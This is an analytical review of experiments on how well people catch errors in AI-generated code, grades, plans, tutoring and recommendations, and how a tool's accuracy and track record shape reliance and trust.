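No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how many planted defects professional developers catch in changes written by AI agents. The closest is *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files containing planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. The experimenters rotated these labels between reviewers.

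Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex passages, but their eye movements suggested that they did not inspect it in more detail. Khojah and colleagues deliberately did not score how many faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Planting defects would be useful here because natural ones are fairly uncommon. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) analysed 302,600 commits (saved changes to a program) by five AI coding assistants. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue that automatic analysis could detect. These issues include poor style as well as bugs and security flaws, and the count excludes any defects the analysis missed.

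*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. Automatic checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 reached an AI reviewer. The model that caught the most rejected 46 of them, though two of those rejections were for reasons other than the planted defect. It also rejected 40 of the harmless changes. An experiment with human reviewers would also need harmless changes and a record of why people rejected each change.

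### Inserted bugs and natural ones

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared two sets of bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors inserted the subtle bugs in one set. The other set contained natural AI errors that a person had already caught while rating ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average.

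The researchers selected the two sets of bugs in opposite ways, so this result doesn't mean that inserted bugs are generally harder to spot than natural ones. The natural set contained only bugs that someone had spotted. For the inserted set, the researchers asked the contractors to check that a language model trained or prompted to criticise code missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Natural bugs that nobody noticed might be harder than either set.

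The work's main purpose was to test whether such a critic helps people review code. Contractors working alone caught far fewer inserted bugs than the models did, even though they had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. On the natural bugs, contractors who started from a critic's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone, but their reviews also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. So people filtered out some of the critic's wrong advice and passed some of it on. Planting false comments at random would show how much wrong advice people filter out.

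Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) found the opposite result for inserted bugs in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, which analysed work by 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words, and a language model wrote it. If the code failed the course's hidden tests, students received it unchanged. If it passed, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. When the first code a student received for a task was faulty, the student's next step succeeded 90% of the time if the bug was inserted and 51% of the time if it was the model's own.

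Here too, the way the bugs arose explains much of the difference between inserted and natural bugs. The system inserted a bug only when a student's description had already produced working code, so little remained to fix. Among students who edited the code themselves, the median repair changed four characters for an inserted bug and 24 for a natural one. Students who instead asked the model again could succeed without finding the bug, because the researchers counted the new code as a success if it worked before the system altered it. Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't claim that the source of the bug caused the difference.

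The experiment also measured how well students fixed wrong code more than how well they noticed it, because their teachers had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and they could see from the tests when the code was wrong. The developers in Oh's study had neither a warning nor a failing test.

How natural bugs are selected affects the share that reviewers catch, even in studies with no inserted bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on past bugs from real projects. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change, but 64.2% of those that people had found afterwards. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which uses different real defects and different reviewing systems, the strongest systems caught about a third. To compare inserted and natural bugs fairly, researchers would need natural bugs not selected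 by who caught them and inserted bugs not filtered for difficulty.

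## Wrong advice in grading, planning and consumer questions

Doctors' and programmers' time is expensive, so many experiments on them involve only a few dozen people. Teachers, students and online workers are easier to recruit in the hundreds. With samples that large, experimenters can show everyone the same error and vary one condition, such as who supposedly made it or what people must do before accepting it.

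### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) surveyed 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise, a list showing which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the student deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the student deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The experimenters told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

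They measured how far each teacher's mark was from the deserved one. A teacher who simply accepted the 5 would be three points away.

| Proposed mark | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

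When the mark was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

Every teacher saw a wrong proposed mark, so the experiment has no comparison group that saw a correct mark or none. Teachers who gave the weak student 4 may have been influenced by the proposed 5, or they may always give a couple of points for effort. The experiment estimates how much the loss from wrong advice (L) differs between the two labels, but not how large it is under either.

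For lenient marks, the confidence interval includes an effect of the AI label as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed both together. But the two separate estimates differ by 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.28 if they are independent, which is not significant. The experimenters also changed the direction of the error by changing the student's answers, so any difference could reflect how teachers treat strong and weak students.

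Teachers could easily find the error by counting the listed correct answers and multiplying by two, yet on average their marks were still off by about half as much as the proposed 5, or more. Many must have been unwilling to overrule the proposed mark, or had their own views on what the work deserved. In Gaube's X-ray experiment, where the right answer was much less obvious, the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to physicians' accuracy.

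The effect occurred even though teachers tended to disapprove of AI grading, rating its ethical acceptability at −1.33 on average on a scale from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues conclude that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks. The label had a significant effect in each of these groups but not in their counterparts. That alone doesn't prove that the groups differ, and the researchers advise caution about some of the comparisons.

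#### What teachers thought of the grader

Goulas and colleagues investigated why the label mattered using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through an intermediate belief. They estimated how the AI label changed teachers' opinion of the grader, then how that opinion predicted the teachers' marks. For harsh marks, they attribute 73% of the label's effect to the grader's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap, so they aren't separate parts of the effect.

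The order of the questions is a more serious problem. Teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, so a teacher who had just left the mark at 5 had a reason to call the grader competent. The decision may therefore have influenced the ratings, rather than the other way around, and Goulas and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

Their account of the ratings is also inconsistent. They explain the larger gap by saying that teachers who saw a harsh mark thought the AI was more competent than a colleague. Elsewhere they report that teachers rated the colleague's ability higher in both scenarios. If so, greater faith in the AI's ability can't explain why teachers deferred to it more. Researchers could test the explanation directly by randomly varying what they tell teachers about the grader's past accuracy, as Goulas and colleagues suggest.

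### Planted errors in writing plans

In the writing experiment described earlier, which had errors in three of five tasks, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) kept the errors the same and varied what people did before judging them. They recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. The plan for analysing product reviews contained a wrong step, the one for reorganising meeting minutes lacked an essential step, and the one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft.

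One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the experimenters checked whether it identified the planted error. They counted accepting a flawed draft as overreliance and rejecting a sound one as underreliance.

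The two error-free tasks help show whether a question improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious. Suppose a question reduces the share of flawed drafts that people accept from 60% to 40%. If the share of sound drafts they reject stays at 10%, their judgement has improved. If it rises from 10% to 30%, they have mostly become more suspicious, and will spend time repairing work that was already good.

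The people asked about assumptions had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, as expected if the question improved their judgement. But the only significant difference in either rate was that they overrelied less than the people asked what would happen if a step failed. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance, but these results are equally consistent with the other question having increased it.

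They also fitted a statistical model to account for differences between people and tasks, and its results contradict the averages. On average, the group asked about assumptions judged the drafts most accurately. In the model, it was the least accurate, with less than half the control group's odds of a correct judgement (p = 0.002, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The model reverses the order of all four groups, and it also shows people as more accurate on flawed tasks, when they were actually less accurate. Possibly the model predicted mistakes and Ghosh and colleagues read its output as predicting correct judgements. If so, asking about assumptions did improve accuracy compared with asking nothing.

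The evidence on underreliance is limited. One of the error-free tasks was a warm-up with a 45-word library notice, which gave people little to object to, so the estimate depends heavily on a single essay. The control group was also more alert than ordinary users might be, because the experimenters offered a bonus for good feedback and everyone rated how ready the draft was before seeing the questions.

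The questions did not significantly increase participants' reported workload. People who answered both found them more helpful than people who answered either one alone, but they did not judge the drafts significantly better. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues saw participants go back to the source documents when they had to answer a question about the plan. This may be one way such questions help, since a missing step is easier to notice with the source documents in view.

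### Doubting, checking and using a false answer

A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a refund has not agreed to evaluate the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to such situations. They express the distinction described earlier using the terms scepticism (doubting an answer), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision).

They classify only six of the 18 studies they list as examining verification, and only two as examining scepticism. If a warning fails to reduce reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, became doubtful but didn't check, or checked and found nothing, and each of these failures would need a different remedy.

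Some of the studies show that people can be sceptical of AI and still rely on it. When Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source of information, the warning lowered general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. In Liu's experiment with misinformation inserted into a language model's replies, some of the 77 participants hesitated over a false statement and then used it anyway.

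General warnings have had weak and mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, so people may have rejected more good advice as well as bad. Specific help looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, and this improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task.

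A warning can change behaviour even when there are no errors to catch. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) studied 252 pupils in Tokyo who used a maths tutor whose hints were all correct. Some pupils read that the tutor's cartoon fox could make mistakes, and the others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. Asking for more hints could be a sign of doubt, but it is a poor way to check the tutor's answers, because a faulty tutor might repeat its mistake.

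Citing sources may help because it makes checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers; an explanation can make an answer seem complete without giving people a way to check it.

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people have been misled. Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose cars using either a language model or ordinary search. People were more satisfied with the language model, even when its mistakes led them to less accurate decisions. A company that surveys customers after a chat could get good ratings even when the chat gave them wrong answers.

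Few of these experiments used a real organisation's chatbot, and a familiar brand might make people less inclined to check. None compared different kinds of content within the same experiment, so they don't show whether customers check a refund rule more carefully than a product description. Wrong advice from a company's chatbot led to a legal case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the misleading information even though the correct information was on another page of its website. A customer who doesn't doubt the chatbot has no reason to look for that page.

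### Tutors that teach mistakes

Learners often lack the knowledge to recognise errors in what they are taught. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether learners would catch factual errors planted in some answers from a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants could consult an online textbook and search the web. They could also report a problem using a button under every answer, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

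Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. The gap of about 35 points combines the benefit of correct answers with the harm from wrong ones (G + L), so it doesn't show how learners would have done with the textbook alone. The design was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways that full random assignment would have prevented.

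Li told Stevens News that some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for an expert to save time, but a beginner may know too little to notice a conflict. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more errors. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Errors lowered practice scores more for women and for people who knew less about statistics than for other participants.

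In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 people to receive either feedback from a language model on 12 maths problems or no feedback. The feedback was always correct for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for a third. The researchers measured learning with tests before and after the lessons, and asked participants to judge how accurate the feedback was.

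Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than learners who received none. They also spent more time on the problems and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes, which made them think harder. Learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at identifying wrong feedback. But these ratings don't establish that noticing the errors caused the improvement.

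Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found in *Math Education with Large Language Models* that people learned more from explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. The wrong explanations may still have contained useful steps. The group that received wrong feedback half the time did not improve significantly more than the group without feedback. It may be harder to learn from a tutor that is unpredictably wrong than from one that is obviously unreliable, but a non-significant result in one group is not enough to establish this.

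The contrast with Li's experiment is probably due partly to the kind of error. A learner can check maths feedback by redoing the calculation, but a beginner can't work out what a statistical term means by reasoning alone. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, most of the 77 primary school pupils could tell a robot's correct maths answers from its incorrect ones, and pupils who answered the questions correctly themselves were better at it.

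*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that shorter chatbot answers helped people detect faulty logic but did not make them consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, people adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. If every answer sounds uncertain, learners can't tell which ones to check and may stop using the correct ones too.

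### Who catches errors, and what checking costs

People caught errors more often when they could do the task themselves, but ability was not always enough. The Greek teachers could see which answers were correct and still left much of the unfairness uncorrected. Li's statistics learners, by contrast, first needed a reason to doubt the chatbot and then had to find and understand the relevant part of a textbook.

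Writing falls somewhere in between. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* describes an experiment in which 639 participants looked for 12 planted errors, including invented citations, logical fallacies and conclusions that the evidence did not support. They caught 54% on average. The best of four groups caught 61% and the others 51% to 53%, and this difference remained after the experimenters accounted for false alarms. The 54% average isn't directly comparable with the 15% in Li's experiment, where people were trying to learn a subject and reported errors as a side task.

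The time needed to find an error also depends on how common errors are. Suppose it takes two minutes to check an answer properly. If three in five answers are wrong, as in the writing experiment, a person finds an error about every three minutes. If one in 50 is wrong, finding each error takes about 100 minutes. A customer with a minor question might reasonably accept a one-in-50 risk of a wrong answer, but a teacher deciding whether a student passes might not.

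## Experiments that vary how accurate the tool is

Planted errors show how people respond to a single wrong suggestion, while an experimental arm with a degraded tool shows how they adapt when the tool is often wrong. They may change how long they spend on each case, how readily they accept suggestions and whether they use the tool at all. These habits affect every case, including those where the advice is right.

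Experiments that vary a tool's accuracy matter because the formula for its net benefit, (1 − e)G − eL, treats G and L as fixed, when they may change with accuracy. In the radiology example, where G is 15 points and L is 25, cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% raises the benefit from 7 points to 11. A better tool might also make radiologists careless, which would increase L. But L would have to exceed 65 points before the benefit fell below 7. Since these radiologists are right only 70% of the time unaided, they would have to follow almost every wrong label to lose that much. Careless radiologists would probably accept more correct labels too, which would raise G. A more accurate tool can therefore make people less careful without making their decisions worse, so researchers need to measure both how careful people are and how good their decisions are.

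### Recruiters with better and worse tools

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, reports an experiment in which a better tool seemed to lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a software job, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers.

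Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one of three tools: one right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, and one that always reported the right answer. The two imperfect tools were real algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their tool was. Recruiters judged four candidates without AI and eight with it, and learned after each decision whether they were right. The main results come from the remaining 32 candidates, on whom they received no feedback.

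| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

These figures are adjusted estimates for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Those with the 75% tool made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence for the headline result is the score in the third row, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. A confident right decision scores 10 and a confident wrong one scores 1. The difference in this score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Recruiters with the worse tool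 could have scored higher by being surer of their right decisions or less sure of their wrong ones, without choosing better candidates.

*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a more recent summary from the HBS AI Institute, still cites the 2022 working paper, and no later version of the paper seems to have appeared. The summary describes the results as clear and striking, which is too strong for the accuracy results.

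The effect on time was much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each résumé as those without AI, while recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 50% longer. Those with the 75% tool did not open significantly more sections of the résumés, so they may have spent the extra time weighing up the recommendation.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate tool scored 74%, but would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation. On this view, their main problem was overruling the tool too often. Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool did no better than the tool would have done alone.

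#### Did recruiters catch the errors?

Dell'Acqua doesn't separately report how often recruiters accepted right and wrong recommendations, but we can estimate both rates from the published averages, using the calculation described earlier for yes-or-no tasks. By this estimate, recruiters with the 85% tool accepted about 78% of its right recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones. Those with the 75% tool accepted about 69% and 5%, respectively.

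The last figure is hard to believe. It would mean recruiters rejected almost every wrong recommendation, although recruiters working alone misjudged 28% of all candidates. Perhaps the adjusted averages can't be combined in this way, or the tool failed on candidates whom people found unusually easy to judge. Reporting decisions separately for right and wrong recommendations would show whether the worse tool made recruiters better at catching errors.

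Dell'Acqua also concludes that experienced recruiters produced most of the benefit of the 75% tool. It raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points among those who said they had considerable recruiting experience, and by 0.4 points among the others. The perfect tool raised it by 10.9 points among the experienced recruiters and 16.8 points among the others. One explanation is that experienced recruiters trust their own judgement more, which helps when the tool is poor and hurts when it is perfect. But the less experienced group had only 49 people across all four conditions, and neither difference between the groups is statistically significant if the two groups' estimates are independent.

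The results by stage don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that recruiters with the worse tool learned to work with it and improved. The tool's benefit was 3.3 points over the first 16 candidates and 3.1 points over the last 16. The extra time recruiters spent on each résumé did fall, from 12 seconds to eight.

### When checking is worth the effort

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people check less when a tool is good because checking is less likely to change their decision. He sets this out in a mathematical model. A candidate is either good enough to interview or not, and the tool gives a score s between 0 and 1. The likelihood of each score is

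a·s^(a−1) for a good candidate, and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) for an unsuitable one

The number *a* measures the tool's precision. When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for good and unsuitable candidates alike, so the score contains no information. As *a* rises, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and unsuitable candidates' near 0.

The recruiter uses the score to update a prior belief about the candidate. If good and unsuitable candidates are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one is good:

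P = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can then study the résumé or go along with the tool. Studying takes effort C but always reveals the right answer, so it is worth 1 − C. Going along with the tool takes no effort and is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is higher. Studying is therefore worthwhile only when P is between C and 1 − C.

Suppose C is 0.2, so recruiters study a résumé only when P is between 0.2 and 0.8. With a precision of 2, P equals the score and all scores are equally common, so recruiters study 60% of résumés and get them all right. On the other 40% they follow the tool and are right 90% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96%. With a precision of 3, P reaches 0.8 at a score of two-thirds, and recruiters study only about 26% of résumés.

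| Precision (a) | Tool's accuracy alone | Résumés studied | Accuracy of decisions | Accuracy minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |

Accuracy is perfect with a useless tool, falls as the tool becomes informative, and eventually rises again. But the last column always rises, because the effort recruiters save outweighs the accuracy they lose. Checking less is therefore rational for recruiters, but it is a problem for an employer who cares about mistakes and not about how hard recruiters work.

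In the model, a tool that is 85% accurate can lead to better or worse decisions than one that is 75% accurate, depending on how much effort checking takes (C). At C = 0.2, the two lead to almost the same accuracy, 95.9% and 96.0%, even though recruiters study only 32% of résumés with the better tool and 60% with the worse one. If checking takes less effort (C = 0.1), the worse tool leads to slightly more accurate decisions, 99.0% against 98.4%. If checking takes more effort (C = 0.3), the better tool leads to more accurate decisions, 92.9% against 91.0%. The model is thus compatible with the similar accuracy of the two groups in the experiment, but also with several other results.

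A more serious problem is that the model assumes effort always gives the right answer. Recruiters with a useless tool therefore make perfect decisions in the model, whereas the real recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. The assumption also means that distrusting the tool can never make a decision worse, but in the experiment recruiters overruled the perfect tool about 15% of the time and were wrong whenever they did. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this simplification and expects that, without it, accuracy would still fall at first as the tool improved but would end up higher with a very precise tool than with a useless one.

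The model also can't explain why recruiters spent more time with the 75% accurate tool than with no tool, since it predicts the most effort when there is no useful advice. People may look again because a fairly reliable tool disagrees with them.

Employers could try to restore effort by paying for it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. One reason may be that supervisors find fewer errors when the tool is better, so a bonus for each error found would have to be larger to make checking worthwhile.

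### What people are told and what they see

The recruiters' two imperfect tools differed in the errors they made and in how the instructions described them. Collins notes that the instructions said the 85% tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% tool had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters could learn little about the difference from the eight practice candidates, since on average the better tool would get about one wrong and the worse tool two. Much of the effect on the recruiters' working time may therefore have come from the description.

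The comparison is still of practical use because it shows what happens when an employer gives staff a less accurate tool and tells them so. It doesn't show what happens when a tool becomes less accurate without its users being told. To separate the effect of the stated accuracy from the effect of the actual errors, researchers have to vary them independently.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked online workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their own. In the first experiment, all 1,994 participants saw the same model predictions, but some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate and others read nothing about its accuracy. The stated accuracies were true, because the researchers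 had built four models that had these accuracies on a larger dataset but gave the same answers on the cases shown.

People switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. The stated accuracy still affected how often people switched after that, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation, down from about 6% before the feedback.

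In another experiment, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues varied the model's stated accuracy and also made it right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions. People who had seen a more accurate model in the first half followed these predictions more often, whatever the model's stated accuracy. Because the second-half advice was identical, the difference must come from what people had come to believe about the model. Dell'Acqua's experiment did not include a set of cases in which everyone got identical advice.

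A stated accuracy can also increase trust when it shouldn't. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of how people detect deception, found that people followed a machine's predictions more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they saw no figure. Explaining the figure as a frequency almost removed this effect. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a system's accuracy easier to understand without improving how people relied on the system.

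#### Learning without being told

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice aren't told how accurate it is, so they have to judge that from experience. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can do this. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The only warning students got was that the model might not always be correct.

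In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. The last figure is high partly because the experimenters chose a question on which the student had little confidence. Even so, students in that group gave the model's argument considerable weight.

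Without feedback, the model's accuracy did not reliably affect how often students accepted its answers. Jones and colleagues report that students accepted 48% of the answers from a model that was always wrong and 38% from one that was always right.

This gap in accuracy is much larger than the one between Dell'Acqua's tools. So whether people adjust to a tool's error rate seems to depend less on the size of the gap than on whether they can learn about it.

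### Bidding to use a faulty tool

People who expect a tool to fail may decide not to use it. Anthis and colleagues measured this choice in the diagram experiment described earlier. People watched a tool make ten attempts, saw a summary of the results and then bid for chances to use it.

The bidding procedure (the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method) rewards people for bidding what the chance is worth to them. After each bid, a computer draws a random price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant pays the price, not the bid, and uses the tool. Someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time should value a chance to win 50 cents at 30 cents. Bidding 40 cents could mean paying 35 for something worth 30, while bidding 20 could mean missing out when the price is 25.

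| Failures out of ten | Average bid | Expected winnings at the tool's earlier success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid the amounts in the last column. Actual bids fell by 6 cents between the best and worst tools, while expected winnings fell by 20 cents. The gap between actual bids and the amounts in the last column was largest for the best tool, which suggests that participants were too reluctant to use it. But low bids don't prove that they underestimated the tool, because they may have disliked risk or doubted their own skill at writing its instructions, which they had to do themselves.

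Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). In a questionnaire, failures on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI more. In an exploratory analysis of those who saw five failures, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less if the failures were on easy diagrams.

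The bids don't measure how well participants detect errors, because participants bid before they saw the tool's new output and had already read in the summary how often it failed. Someone who bid 40 cents might still check every diagram carefully.

### Early and late errors

Two tools with the same error rate can affect people differently if one makes its errors early and the other late. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images, either as military operators looking for threats or as moderators protecting children on social media. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, at the start, at the end or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

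Average trust was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the last image had a severe error. Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust most, especially in the military setting. But the significant differences they list for that setting are between severe late errors and minor or no errors, not between severe late and severe early errors, so the effect of timing alone is less certain. They also asked for ratings immediately after the last image, so people who saw a late error had no chance to regain trust. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI.

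Longer experiments show that trust can recover but can also suffer lasting damage. Yu (2019) found that people's trust gradually moved towards a system's actual accuracy, rising for systems that were right more than 70% of the time and falling for less accurate ones. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found that as few as five confidently wrong predictions reduced trust over many later interactions. This may be partly because confident errors leave people unsure which of the system's later confident answers to believe.

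Losing trust after an error can lead to mistakes. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who learned the outcome of each prediction generally came to trust an accurate AI more and to perform better. But when following the AI made a prediction worse, they trusted it less on the next task and their own error increased. This was an exploratory finding.

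Such patterns can also arise because some people never trusted the AI much. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at cases where someone with a very firm opinion barely moved after the AI contradicted it, and so presumably thought the AI was wrong. On the next task, people changed their view in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. Most of this gap came from people who seldom changed their minds anyway, rather than from a reaction to an obvious mistake. Adjusting for differences between people, rounds and starting opinions shrank the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant.

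Because timing can matter in these ways, experimenters who plant several kinds of error should randomise when each kind appears. Otherwise, they may mistake an effect of timing for a difference between kinds of error.

### Whether G and L stay fixed

Jones and colleagues' fifth conversation roughly tests how a tool's track record affects G and L. Because the model always disagreed with the student's first answer, its right advice could only correct a wrong answer, and its wrong advice could only lead the student away from a correct one. The table shows how often each happened when students had received feedback. The figures for corrections are derived from the published overall rates.

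| Model's record in the first four conversations | Wrong answers corrected by right advice | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | about 94% | 96% |
| Right half the time | about 87% | 71% |

Seeing errors reduced the harm from wrong advice by 25 points and the benefit of right advice by only about 7. If this pattern were general, a tool could make more errors before it did harm than if G and L were fixed. But each percentage comes from only 16 to 24 students, and the two reductions did not differ significantly. The pattern was the opposite among students whose model had always been wrong. Their confidence moved less in response to both kinds of advice than that of students whose model had always been right, and the reduction was larger for right advice (p = 0.04).

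The recruiters' results also suggest that reliance changes with the error rate. If G and L were fixed, cutting the share of wrong recommendations from 25% to 15% would raise accuracy by a tenth of G + L, or 4 points if G + L were 40 points, roughly as in Gaube's X-ray experiment. Accuracy was instead one point lower with the better tool (95% confidence interval roughly 4 points lower to 2 points higher). Fixed values could still fit this result if G + L were about 20 points or less. The two tools also made their errors on different candidates, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

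It is therefore unsafe to assume that G and L measured at a 30% error rate apply at 2%, particularly if people know how accurate the tool is or learn the right answers as they work. The assumption is more reasonable when people have neither piece of information, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback. It may also hold for small changes in accuracy that nobody notices.

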